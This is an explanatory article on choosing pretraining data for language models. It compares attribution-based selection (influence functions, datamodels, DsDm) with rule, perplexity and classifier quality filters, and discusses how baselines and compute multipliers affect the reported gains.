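# Attribution-based data selection compared with quality filtering: how much capability it adds

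## What selecting training data means and how its gains are measured

Training data selection is the choice of which documents a language model learns from. Developers take most of those documents from the public web, which holds far more text than one training run can use. Much of it is worthless for training, such as spam, navigation menus and copies of the same press release on hundreds of sites. A better choice gives a better model for the same amount of computing. Developers usually choose with quality filters, which score documents using little computing and without checking how they affect the model in training. Data attribution takes more computing. It estimates how individual training examples change a model's behaviour, and a developer can use the estimates to pick the examples that help most. The meaning of even a large published gain from attribution depends on what the researchers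 compared it with, and in practice the comparison that matters is with a good filter.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, given the ones before it. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A model may have anywhere from millions to more than a trillion parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

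The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For one token it equals −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With p at one half the loss is about 0.7, and with p at one in a hundred it is about 4.6. In the notation that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use, training searches for the parameters Θ that maximise

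Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

the summed log-probability of each token uᵢ given the k tokens before it. Maximising that sum is the same thing as minimising the total loss.

After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A document affects the finished model only through these adjustments. Attribution methods use the fact that an adjustment that improves prediction on one document may improve or worsen it on another.

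The usual estimate of the compute involved comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A forward pass, which produces the predictions, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes about four. Training compute C is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens needs about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) put this at 3,700 hours on one H100 chip in *DataComp-LM*.

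For a model of a given size, a compute budget fixes the number of training tokens, so including one document means leaving out another. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a public benchmark for data selection, supplies 7.85 trillion tokens to choose from for that same run. Any selection method, including random sampling, has to leave out more than 98% of them.

### From crawl to training set

Open datasets usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. Its November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages, or about 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The pages come as HTML, so extraction software has to separate the text from menus, cookie notices and layout code. Common Crawl also supplies text versions, but these keep much of the clutter. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained a clearly better model on text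 they extracted from the HTML with software of their own choice than on Common Crawl's text versions.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) sorts the many filtering rules in use by what they check: a count of some item, repetition, the presence of a given string, a ratio (such as letters to other characters) or a summary statistic. These rules are crude. C4, an early and still popular web corpus, excludes every line without closing punctuation and every document that contains a curly bracket, which removes stray web code and probably many programming lessons too. Other rules remove legal and medical text by mistake, and van Duijn and colleagues note that automated filters can suppress text in African American English.

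Deduplication removes copies. Comparing every pair among billions of documents is infeasible, so developers compare short fingerprints instead. In MinHash, the technique used for FineWeb, two documents whose five-word sequences overlap by a fraction s agree on any one hash value with probability s. Penedo and colleagues compute 112 such values per document, in 14 groups of 8, and treat two documents as duplicates if at least one whole group matches. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and over 99% for s = 0.9. More deduplication is not always better. When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, the text that remained from one 2013 snapshot produced a worse model than the text removed from it, once the removed text had been deduplicated on its own.

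Finally, a program scores every remaining document, and the developer keeps those above a cut-off, say the top 10%. How strict the cut-off can be depends on how much text the training run needs. A common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is 20 tokens per parameter, but van Duijn and colleagues list one model, LLaMA-3 8B, whose developers used 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A developer who needs 15 trillion tokens but discards nine tenths of a corpus that size has to train on the rest about ten times, and repeated text tends to teach a model less than fresh text.

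Every stage removes a lot of data. FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens after extraction and a first set of rules, 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion after more rules. A classifier for educational value then selected a subset of 1.3 trillion. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, reports 1.65 billion documents after extraction, 731 million after rules and 148 million after deduplication. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, still lists extraction, rule-based filtering and MinHash deduplication in the same order.

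### Looks and effect

A quality filter scores a document by its text, for example by how closely it resembles a set of good examples or how well a small reference model predicts its words. Unlike attribution, it doesn't estimate how training on the document affects the model.

Attribution-based selection chooses documents by their estimated effect on the trained model. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) defines the ideal selection as the solution to an optimisation problem. Given a pool of documents, a training procedure and a target set of examples on which the model should do well, the goal is to find the subset of k documents that produces the model with the lowest average loss on the target set. Solving this exactly would mean training a model on every possible subset of that size, and the pool in *DSDM* held about 217 million pieces of text. Attribution methods instead estimate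 each document's influence, which is the change in target loss that comes from training on it. Two ways to do this are influence functions, a tool from statistics, and datamodels, which predict a model's loss from the list of examples in its training set.

A document's resemblance to the target task can be a poor guide to how much training on it helps. One of Engstrom and colleagues' target sets was SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test that uses Wikipedia passages. A method that matches documents to the target by their wording picked text that included an encyclopaedic passage on the Greek Bible of Alexandria. Engstrom and colleagues' own method, DsDm, picked text that included a garbled advertisement for leather sofas in Toronto, but its picks produced the better model on SQuAD. The text that DsDm ranked lowest often contained questions and answers, which seem suited to a reading test, yet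 training on it was worse than training on random text.

Research is dual-use when the same knowledge serves both protective and risky ends, so restricting one use tends to hold back the other. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes this problem for AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders want. Attribution is also dual-use. Researchers first used datamodels mainly for reliability work, such as detecting poisoned training data, and Engstrom and colleagues then used them to make models more capable.

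### How researchers measure a gain

A fair test of a selection method changes only the training data. Li and colleagues fix the model, training code and settings at each scale, and every method selects documents from the same candidate pool. The baseline is the same model trained on a random sample of that pool.

Leaving out the random baseline can easily make a selection method look better than it is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) illustrates this in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured the reasoning was and kept the best 15,607. They had predicted a gain of more than two points over a random draw of the same size. The selected examples gave an average score of 69.5 and the random draw 69.0, a difference well within the noise. All 62,562 examples together also gave 69.5, so without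 the random draw, the researchers could have credited their selection method with removing three quarters of the data without lowering the score.

Raw accuracies are awkward to average because guessing scores 25% on a four-option test and next to nothing on an open question. Li and colleagues' Core score corrects for this by calculating (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) for each of 22 tasks and averaging the results. On the 0-to-100 scale used here, guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, so a model that gets 40% right on a four-option test scores 20 on that task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the name "Core" for a plain average of accuracies on ten benchmarks, so its figures are not comparable with DCLM's.

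Gaining two points of Core score by training longer may take little extra compute or a great deal, so researchers also convert gains into compute. The compute multiplier is how many times more training compute the baseline needs to reach the same performance. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a 2x multiplier cuts the cost of a coding result from $10 million to $5 million.

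Estimating a compute multiplier reliably requires training many models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* trained 53 models per dataset, of different sizes and on different amounts of text, and fitted curves of accuracy against compute. At each level of accuracy, it divided the compute the baseline needed by the compute the method needed, then averaged the ratios. Where the curves are nearly flat, a tiny difference in accuracy produces a large multiplier, which is a reason to look at both the accuracy difference and the multiplier.

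### Why a gain depends on its baseline

In an invented example, a pool of 1,000 web pages contains 800 junk pages worth nothing to the model, 100 ordinary pages worth 1 point each, and 100 very useful pages worth 2 points each. The training run has room for 100 pages, and for simplicity their points add up. An attribution method picks 80 very useful pages and 20 ordinary ones. A quality filter removes all the junk but does not separate very useful pages from ordinary ones, and the developer then draws 100 pages at random from the 200 that remain.

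| How the developer picks 100 pages | Junk | Ordinary | Useful | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the raw pool | 80 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| At random from the filtered pool | 0 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| By attribution | 0 | 20 | 80 | 180 |

Attribution gains 150 points over random selection from the raw pool, but only 30 over random selection from the filtered pool. It picks the same 100 pages in both cases, so the trained model would be the same. The gain is smaller in the second comparison because filtering out the junk already raises the score of random selection by 120 points.

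Real filters seem to work in much this way. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that they help mainly by removing bad data at scale, rather than by picking out a small, excellent subset. Gains at one stage of a pipeline also shrink once a later stage has run. *FLUX* (2026) compares DCLM's pipeline with Blu-WERP. Blu-WERP was measurably ahead right after text extraction, but most of that lead was gone after both pipelines had applied their rules.

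Compute multipliers behave the same way, except that they are ratios. BETR, the method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. It is not an attribution method, but the same arithmetic applies to attribution. On one pool, BETR reached a multiplier of 4.7 over no filtering, and DCLM's filter reached 2.6. BETR's multiplier over DCLM's filter was 1.8, about 4.7 divided by 2.6. Multipliers also depend on the pool. On Nemotron-CC, whose makers had removed duplicates more thoroughly and added machine-rewritten text, a filter of DCLM's design reached only 1.9 over no filtering. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports average multipliers for a single method from 1.27 to 2.42, depending on the baseline.

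What attribution adds to filtering is therefore a difference between two differences. Write P for the performance of a model trained on attribution's choice, the filter's choice or a random choice. The marginal gain of attribution is

[P(attribution) − P(random)] − [P(filter) − P(random)].

In principle P(random) cancels, so one could compare attribution with the filter directly, which is the best experiment where it has been run. Often the two bracketed terms come from different papers, and then P(random) cancels only if both papers drew their random sample from the same pool and trained the same model on the same budget. If one team sampled raw web text and the other sampled text that had already passed a set of rules, the subtraction means very little. Noise is also a bigger problem in this comparison, because a difference that would be trivial next to a gain of 150 points can obscure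 a gain of 30. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data for this reason. Li and colleagues concede that they could not explore run-to-run variation sufficiently.

The compute budget has to cover selection as well as training. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two plans each get 100 units of training compute. The plan with selected data wins, but finding that data took another 20 units. If the total budget is 100 units, this selection leaves 80 for training, while random selection leaves nearly all 100. Random selection may then overtake if the last 20 units of training still improve the model, but the selected data can keep its lead if they hardly matter.

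Twenty units is a realistic figure. At an estimated two operations per parameter per token, one forward pass of DCLM's 6.9-billion-parameter model over its whole 7.85-trillion-token pool would take about 19 times as much compute as training the model, and computing gradients would add more. Researchers reduce this by scoring only part of the pool, or by scoring with a much smaller proxy model in the hope that the documents that help it will also help the large model.

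## How quality filters work and how much they gain

The simplest quality filters are hand-written rules based on counts, and the most elaborate are classifiers that predict a large language model's ratings. In 2024 the best classifier raised the Core score roughly three to four points above what rules alone achieved, and attribution has to improve on that result.

### Rules

Besides checking punctuation and curly brackets, C4's rules drop lines that mention JavaScript or cookie policies, pages with too little text, and pages that contain "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that web designers use. The filtering rules for Gopher, a later language model, check the number of words, the amount of repetition and the presence of stop words such as "the" and "of", which are nearly always present in normal English prose but often missing from lists of keywords. RefinedWeb, a dataset from 2023, combined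 rules like Gopher's with a language detector and two kinds of deduplication.

Li and colleagues trained the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on four public datasets. RefinedWeb gave a Core score of 36.9, compared with 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma and 35.3 for RedPajama, even though Dolma and RedPajama also include hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia. Filtering rules probably don't explain the whole lead, because the three weaker datasets use the text versions that Common Crawl supplies, and in a separate test with a smaller model, better text extraction alone added more than three points.

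A filtering rule can improve a model but remove too much text. Penedo and colleagues tested C4's filtering rules by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each. The closing-punctuation rule improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other rules together improved scores even more and removed only about 7%, so they left the punctuation rule out.

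They then searched for gentler rules using the 2013 snapshot, for which they had a better and a worse version. They computed more than 50 statistics on both, such as average line length, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse version. This produced 16 candidate rules, and they chose three of them based on training runs. These rules remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

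### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter keeps the documents that a reference language model predicts well. For a document x of n tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

which is the exponential of the average loss per token. An average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

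CCNet, an early pipeline of this kind, used a model that predicts each word from the few words before it, based on how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. Li and colleagues used a 154-million-parameter neural network that they trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers.

Predictable text isn't always useful. A page that repeats one sentence forty times is very easy to predict, while good code can get a high perplexity from a model trained mostly on encyclopaedia articles and books. It therefore makes sense to apply rules and deduplication first, which also saves compute. Running even this small network over DCLM's whole 7.85-trillion-token pool would take about two fifths as much compute as the training run the data is for.

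### Classifier filters

To build a classifier filter, a developer collects positive examples, which stand for good text, and negative examples, usually random web pages. The developer then trains a classifier to tell the two apart. A document's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the document belongs with the positives.

DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a small and very fast text-classification program from 2016. FastText keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every word and, in DCLM's version, for every bigram, which is a pair of neighbouring words. To score a document it averages the vectors of all the words and bigrams in it and computes

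s(x) = σ(w · v̄(x) + b),

where v̄(x) is the average vector, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Beyond neighbouring pairs, word order has no effect on the score. The classifier can pick up the vocabulary of a good explanation but has no way of checking whether the explanation is right. Bigrams helped a little: they raised Core from 40.0 to 41.0 in a test with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

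Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. 100,000 of the positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training AI assistants. The rest came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joins a question to its top-rated answer, and the team used only questions with at least three comments and a top answer that scored at least 5 points. The negatives were random pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. The final filter keeps the 10% of documents that the classifier scores highest.

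Penedo and colleagues instead got their labels from a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which rated 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They prompted it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

Rating all 15 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would have taken far too much compute, so the team built a classifier that needs less. It combines an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, with a linear regression that predicts Llama's rating from the vector. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and tested it on the other 50,000. At the filter's threshold, a rating of at least 3, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. (F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the pages that Llama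 rated 3 or more and selects few others.) Scoring FineWeb with the classifier still took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, more than the 3,700 hours that DCLM's 6.9-billion-parameter training run takes.

Models trained on the selected subset, FineWeb-Edu, did much better on tests of knowledge. Penedo and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next-best open dataset, Matrix, needed about 300 billion to match it. The cut-off of 3 was a compromise between performance on such tests and on others like HellaSwag. A cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens rather than 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a dataset built from FineWeb.

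### Gains in DCLM's comparison

Before 2024, it was hard to tell which of these filters worked best because researchers usually tested them on different models. DCLM lets researchers compare filters on the same models at five scales. At the 1B-1x scale, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 1.64 trillion, which takes 240 hours on one H100. The "1x" stands for the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest scale, 7B-2x, uses twice that. Small runs predicted the results of larger ones well, with a correlation of 0.956 between scores at 1B-1x and 7B-1x across ten selection methods.

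Li and colleagues compared filters at 1B-1x in 2024. Every filter started from web text that had already gone through RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication.

| Filter | Core | Change from rules alone |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank, top 20% | 26.1 | −1.4 |
| Semantic deduplication | 27.1 | −0.4 |
| Classifier on embeddings | 27.2 | −0.3 |
| Rules alone | 27.5 | 0 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 | +1.1 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 | +1.5 |
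| Top-k average logits | 29.2 | +1.7 |
| fastText | 30.2 | +2.7 |

PageRank measures how central a website is in the web's network of links, and semantic deduplication removes documents that have nearly the same meaning as others. AskLLM prompts a language model to judge whether each document is suitable for training. The "top-k" method resembles perplexity filtering but measures how confident the reference model is that the right word is among a few reasonable choices. Several plausible methods made the model worse, and one of the simplest worked best.

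The classifier adds 2.7 points to rules, so its gain over raw web text would be larger. Its 1.2-point lead over perplexity filtering is less certain, because Li and colleagues considered a 1.0-point difference within the range of chance when they compared deduplication methods at the same scale. Their finished dataset also scores 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 in three comparisons at 1B-1x, perhaps partly because the comparisons used slightly different versions of it.

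At 7B-1x the classifier raised Core from 38.3 to 41.0, again a gain of 2.7 points. When the team trained with a higher learning rate, which makes each parameter update larger, the classifier raised Core by 4.4 points, from 39.7 to 44.1. In that pair of runs, it also raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 38.3%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model trained without the classifier did barely better than chance.

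Most of the gain depends on a strict cut-off. With the original learning rate, keeping the top 10% gave a Core score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The last score is barely above that of rules alone.

In this setting, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on about 140 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 38.7, while one trained on the same amount of DCLM's filtered text scored 44.1. The two datasets also differ in text extraction and deduplication, so the classifiers may not account for all of the gap.

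A good filter can remove the benefit of other improvements. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange posts and code. This raised the Core score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points and of one trained on RefinedWeb by 1.4, but with DCLM's filtered text it lowered the score by 1.2. An attribution method tested only on C4 could also lose its gain on well-filtered text.

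### Why the positive examples matter so much

The 7B-1x experiments included four sets of positive examples, each with the top 10% kept. OpenWebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. The GPT-3-style mix combines OpenWebText2 with Wikipedia and books, roughly as OpenAI did when filtering GPT-3's training data.

| Positive examples | Core | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |
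| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3-style mix | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| No classifier (rules alone) | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |

The fastText classifier trained with OpenHermes and ELI5 as positive examples scored 3.5 points higher on Core than the one trained with the best conventional choice. That gap is larger than the better classifier's gain over rule-based filtering, and the other three classifiers did worse than no classifier. Comparing an attribution method with a fastText classifier therefore means little unless we know which positive examples the classifier was trained on.

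A classifier can use any difference between positive and negative examples, including those unrelated to quality. At least one of the section titles "See Also" and "References" appears in 90% of Wikipedia articles, so Li and colleagues removed both titles before training. Otherwise the classifier might have selected pages largely for having those headings. Subtler features of Wikipedia, such as its tone and subjects, remain in the data.

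Another reason is probably that OpenHermes and ELI5 resemble the benchmarks. They consist of questions and instructions with helpful answers, and many benchmarks consist of questions. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain, because accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag rose slightly when the team removed passages matching items from either test from the filtered text. Choosing positives closer to the benchmarks can help more. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the average benchmark score was 51.4 with OpenHermes and ELI5 as positives and 53.8 with the benchmark-matching method BETR.

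Human judgments of document quality were a poor guide to which filters produce better models. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors whether documents belonged in a training set, collecting three opinions on each of 499 documents. Any two annotators agreed 71% of the time on average. The researchers then measured how often each filter ranked a document that people approved of above one they rejected. AskLLM did so about 82% of the time, and both the best and the worst fastText classifiers about 73%. Yet models trained on AskLLM's selection scored about 28.5 on Core, while models trained on several of the fastText classifiers' selections scored more than 31.

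Most individual benchmarks showed no visible relationship either. Li and colleagues suggest that human curators may choose too narrow a range of text. A sample of 499 documents is too small to support many conclusions about rare kinds of page, but it's large enough to show that a filter that agrees more closely with people isn't reliably better.

### Why classifier filters help

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* tested the obvious explanation for the gains and found it mostly wrong. Under that explanation, the classifier finds web pages like the positive examples, so the model learns roughly what it would have learned from a huge supply of such examples.

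The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered web text, varying the filter's positive examples and the fraction of documents kept. With most sets of positives, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC. The models' loss on the positives fell at first, but with most sets it rose again as filtering became stricter. With the strictest filters, it was sometimes higher than for a model trained on unfiltered text. This suggests that stricter filters did not keep selecting pages that more closely resembled the positives.

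The mathematics of classification explains how this can happen. Write p₊(x) for how common a document like x is among the positives and p₋(x) for how common it is on the web. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

s(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x)),

which depends only on the ratio p₊(x)/p₋(x). Suppose that encyclopaedia-style summaries make up 10% of the positives and 5% of the web, and patient step-by-step explanations make up 2% of the positives and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 20. The classifier ranks the explanations far above the summaries, although the positives contain five times as many summaries. What gets a page to the top is being unlike ordinary web text as well as being like the positives.

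The filter therefore also ranks the positive examples. The researchers split one positive set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group. The positives that look most like the general web are more likely to be noisy, and the top groups were closer to the ARC-Easy questions. A model trained on filtered text predicts the low-scoring positives less well but does better on the test.

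In one of the paper's experiments, the high-quality set was the top 20% of web pages according to a first classifier, because the researchers needed enough text to train on. They used these pages as the positive examples for a second classifier, which selected the top 1% of the web. Training on that 1% gave an accuracy of 53.8%, against 50.1% for the high-quality set. The experiment shows that a second, much stricter round of filtering helps. It is weaker evidence about whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection of carefully written text.

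Another comparison used CRISP, which tries to reproduce the mix of documents in the positive set rather than rank documents by the ratio. When the positives were OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, CRISP's models predicted the positives better but did worse on the benchmark. Matching the positives closely does help when they are examples of the task itself. With ARC-Easy questions as the positives, CRISP's models were more accurate on ARC-Easy.

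The same paper questions whether the classifier's score measures quality in any general sense. If it did, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict lower-scoring text. When the researchers degraded text by shuffling the words in some documents, models trained on the cleaner mixtures mostly did better on the dirtier ones too. They found no such pattern with classifier scores. The paper concludes that the score reflects similarity of style and subject more than quality, and that filtering mainly brings the training text closer to what the benchmarks test, which leaves room for attribution to do better.

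### Where classifier filters fail

A filter that favors one style discards good text in other styles. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) retrained DCLM's classifier and found news articles among the documents it gave a 0% probability of being high-quality. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat text outside the question-and-answer format as bad. FineWeb-Edu is biased by topic, with a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it are also worse at predicting ordinary web text and Reddit posts.

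Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM's filtered text are weaker at code and mathematics, and they added dedicated collections for both when they trained their final model. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, filtering with a classifier that used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as its positive examples improved ARC-Easy accuracy at first, but accuracy dropped when the cut-off was very strict, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

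Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*) compared DCLM's classifier with a method that selects only for variety, to measure how much quality filtering hurts performance on code. This method represents each document as a vector and repeatedly adds the documents that differ most from those already selected. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on seven language tests and loss on code in bits per byte (lower is better).

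| Web text selected by | Language tests (%) | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47.66 | 2.73 |
| DCLM's classifier, top 40% | 50.21 | 2.67 |
| Variety, 40% kept | 48.91 | 2.56 |

Ma and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of diversity, which seems too strong. The classifier's selection still beat a random one for code, though it gained much less than selecting for variety did. Replacing 30% of the training text with real program code narrowed the gap between the two methods but didn't close it. The researchers' classifier kept 40% of documents rather than DCLM's usual 10%, so the standard filter may lose more.

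A less visible weakness is that a classifier depends on which examples happen to be in its training sample. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained classifiers for several languages and then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the selected text. They repeated the procedure with a different random seed, the number that determines which examples the computer draws. Nothing else about the method changed. These are the models' average accuracies in per cent:

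| Language | No classifier | Classifier | Classifier, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.54 | 40.89 | 40.13 |
| Spanish | 36.35 | 37.53 | 38.36 |
| Chinese | 40.24 | 41.90 | 41.78 |
| Arabic | 37.11 | 37.08 | 37.34 |

Changing the classifier's seed cut its gain by more than half in French and raised it by about 70% in Spanish. The Chinese result hardly changed, and in Arabic the classifier made little difference with either seed. In French, changing the seed for the language model's training moved the average by only 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the classifier's seed. One new draw per language gives only a rough idea of the variation. Still, if a selection method beats a single trained classifier by half a point, the cause could be an unlucky draw of the classifier's examples.

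Using every available positive example did not help in French, where the average was 40.51. With one classifier trained on many languages together, Turki and colleagues raised the French average from 40.64 to 42.09 by keeping 15% of documents instead of 10%. The best cut-off appears to depend on the classifier and the language, since keeping 10% worked better than keeping 15% in DCLM's English experiments.

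### Filters in the open pipelines of 2025 and 2026

The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, whose results date from 2024, are still in use. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores web pages with ten fastText classifiers: DCLM's, a faster version of FineWeb-Edu's, three from Nemotron-CC and five from GneissWeb. Four of the GneissWeb classifiers score pages by subject, such as science or medicine, and the other six classifiers predict how useful a page is for pretraining. The paper treats such scores only as a proxy for benchmark performance, not as a measure of a document's intrinsic quality.

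The biggest change is in how developers use the scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, replaces DCLM's single cut-off with a sliding scale. A fastText classifier sorts the documents into 24 topics. Within each topic, the pipeline discards the lowest-scoring 40% and repeats better documents more often, up to seven times for the best. Because the pipeline ranks documents within each topic, a topic whose pages all score poorly stays in the training data, whereas a single cut-off for the whole web could remove it.

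*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Reflection's 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, which was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection curated web text, code and scientific documents separately, and says that methods specific to each field helped preserve valuable text on science, mathematics and code. General web filters are weak on code and mathematics, and separate curation is one way to avoid that problem.

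## Choosing data with datamodels: TRAK and DsDm

DsDm, short for dataset selection with datamodels, estimates how each piece of text in the pool would affect the trained model. It builds on influence functions and datamodels, and uses an approximation called TRAK to make the calculation practical. In its main test, models trained on DsDm's selection matched models trained on a random sample with about twice the compute. DsDm also beat classifiers in that test, but they were weak.

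### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. Statisticians devised the technique for simple models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) sets out the derivation in two steps.

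The first step works out how the extra weight moves the parameters. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise it. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The new minimum lies a short distance Δθ from the old one. Over that distance the gradient of R changes from zero to about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

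HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The second step multiplies this movement by the gradient of the loss on a target example t:

change in target loss ≈ −ε ∇L(t, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The formula reads from right to left. The training gradient is the push the example gives the parameters, the inverse Hessian turns that push into a movement, and the target gradient turns the movement into a change in loss. In a model with one parameter, these are ordinary numbers. If the target gradient is 2, the training gradient is 3 and the curvature is 6, the target loss changes by −1 per unit of extra weight, so the example helps. If the training gradient is −3 instead, the loss rises by 1 and the example hurts. Raising the curvature to 60 makes the parameter move a tenth as far, which makes the effect on the loss ten times smaller.

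The Hessian makes this impractical for large models. A model with N parameters has a Hessian with N² entries. For a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, the Hessian would take up about 62 petabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it is even harder than storing it. Koh and Liang's implementation therefore computes the Hessian's product with particular vectors without storing the full matrix. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Hessian with a much simpler approximation called EK-FAC, which made the method usable on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Ranking a whole pool still requires a gradient for every document in it.

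The derivation of influence functions also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss surface near it is smooth and convex. Neither is true of a typical neural network. Koh and Liang acknowledge this but still found the approximations informative. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

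### Datamodels

A more direct approach is to train many models on different subsets of the data and see which examples tend to go with a low loss. A linear datamodel summarises the results. For a given target example, it predicts the loss of a model trained on a subset S as

predicted loss = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S,

where b is a constant and wᵢ is the weight of training example i. A negative weight means that including the example lowers the loss. To find the weights, researchers draw thousands of random subsets, train a model on each, record its loss on the target example, and fit a linear regression from the list of included examples to the loss. A penalty in the regression pushes most weights to zero, because most training examples have little effect on any one prediction.

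*Datamodels* (2022) tested whether addition could predict the results of a process as complicated as neural network training. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They chose subsets that the regression had not seen, trained 100 models on each, and compared the models' average output with the prediction. The two matched almost perfectly.

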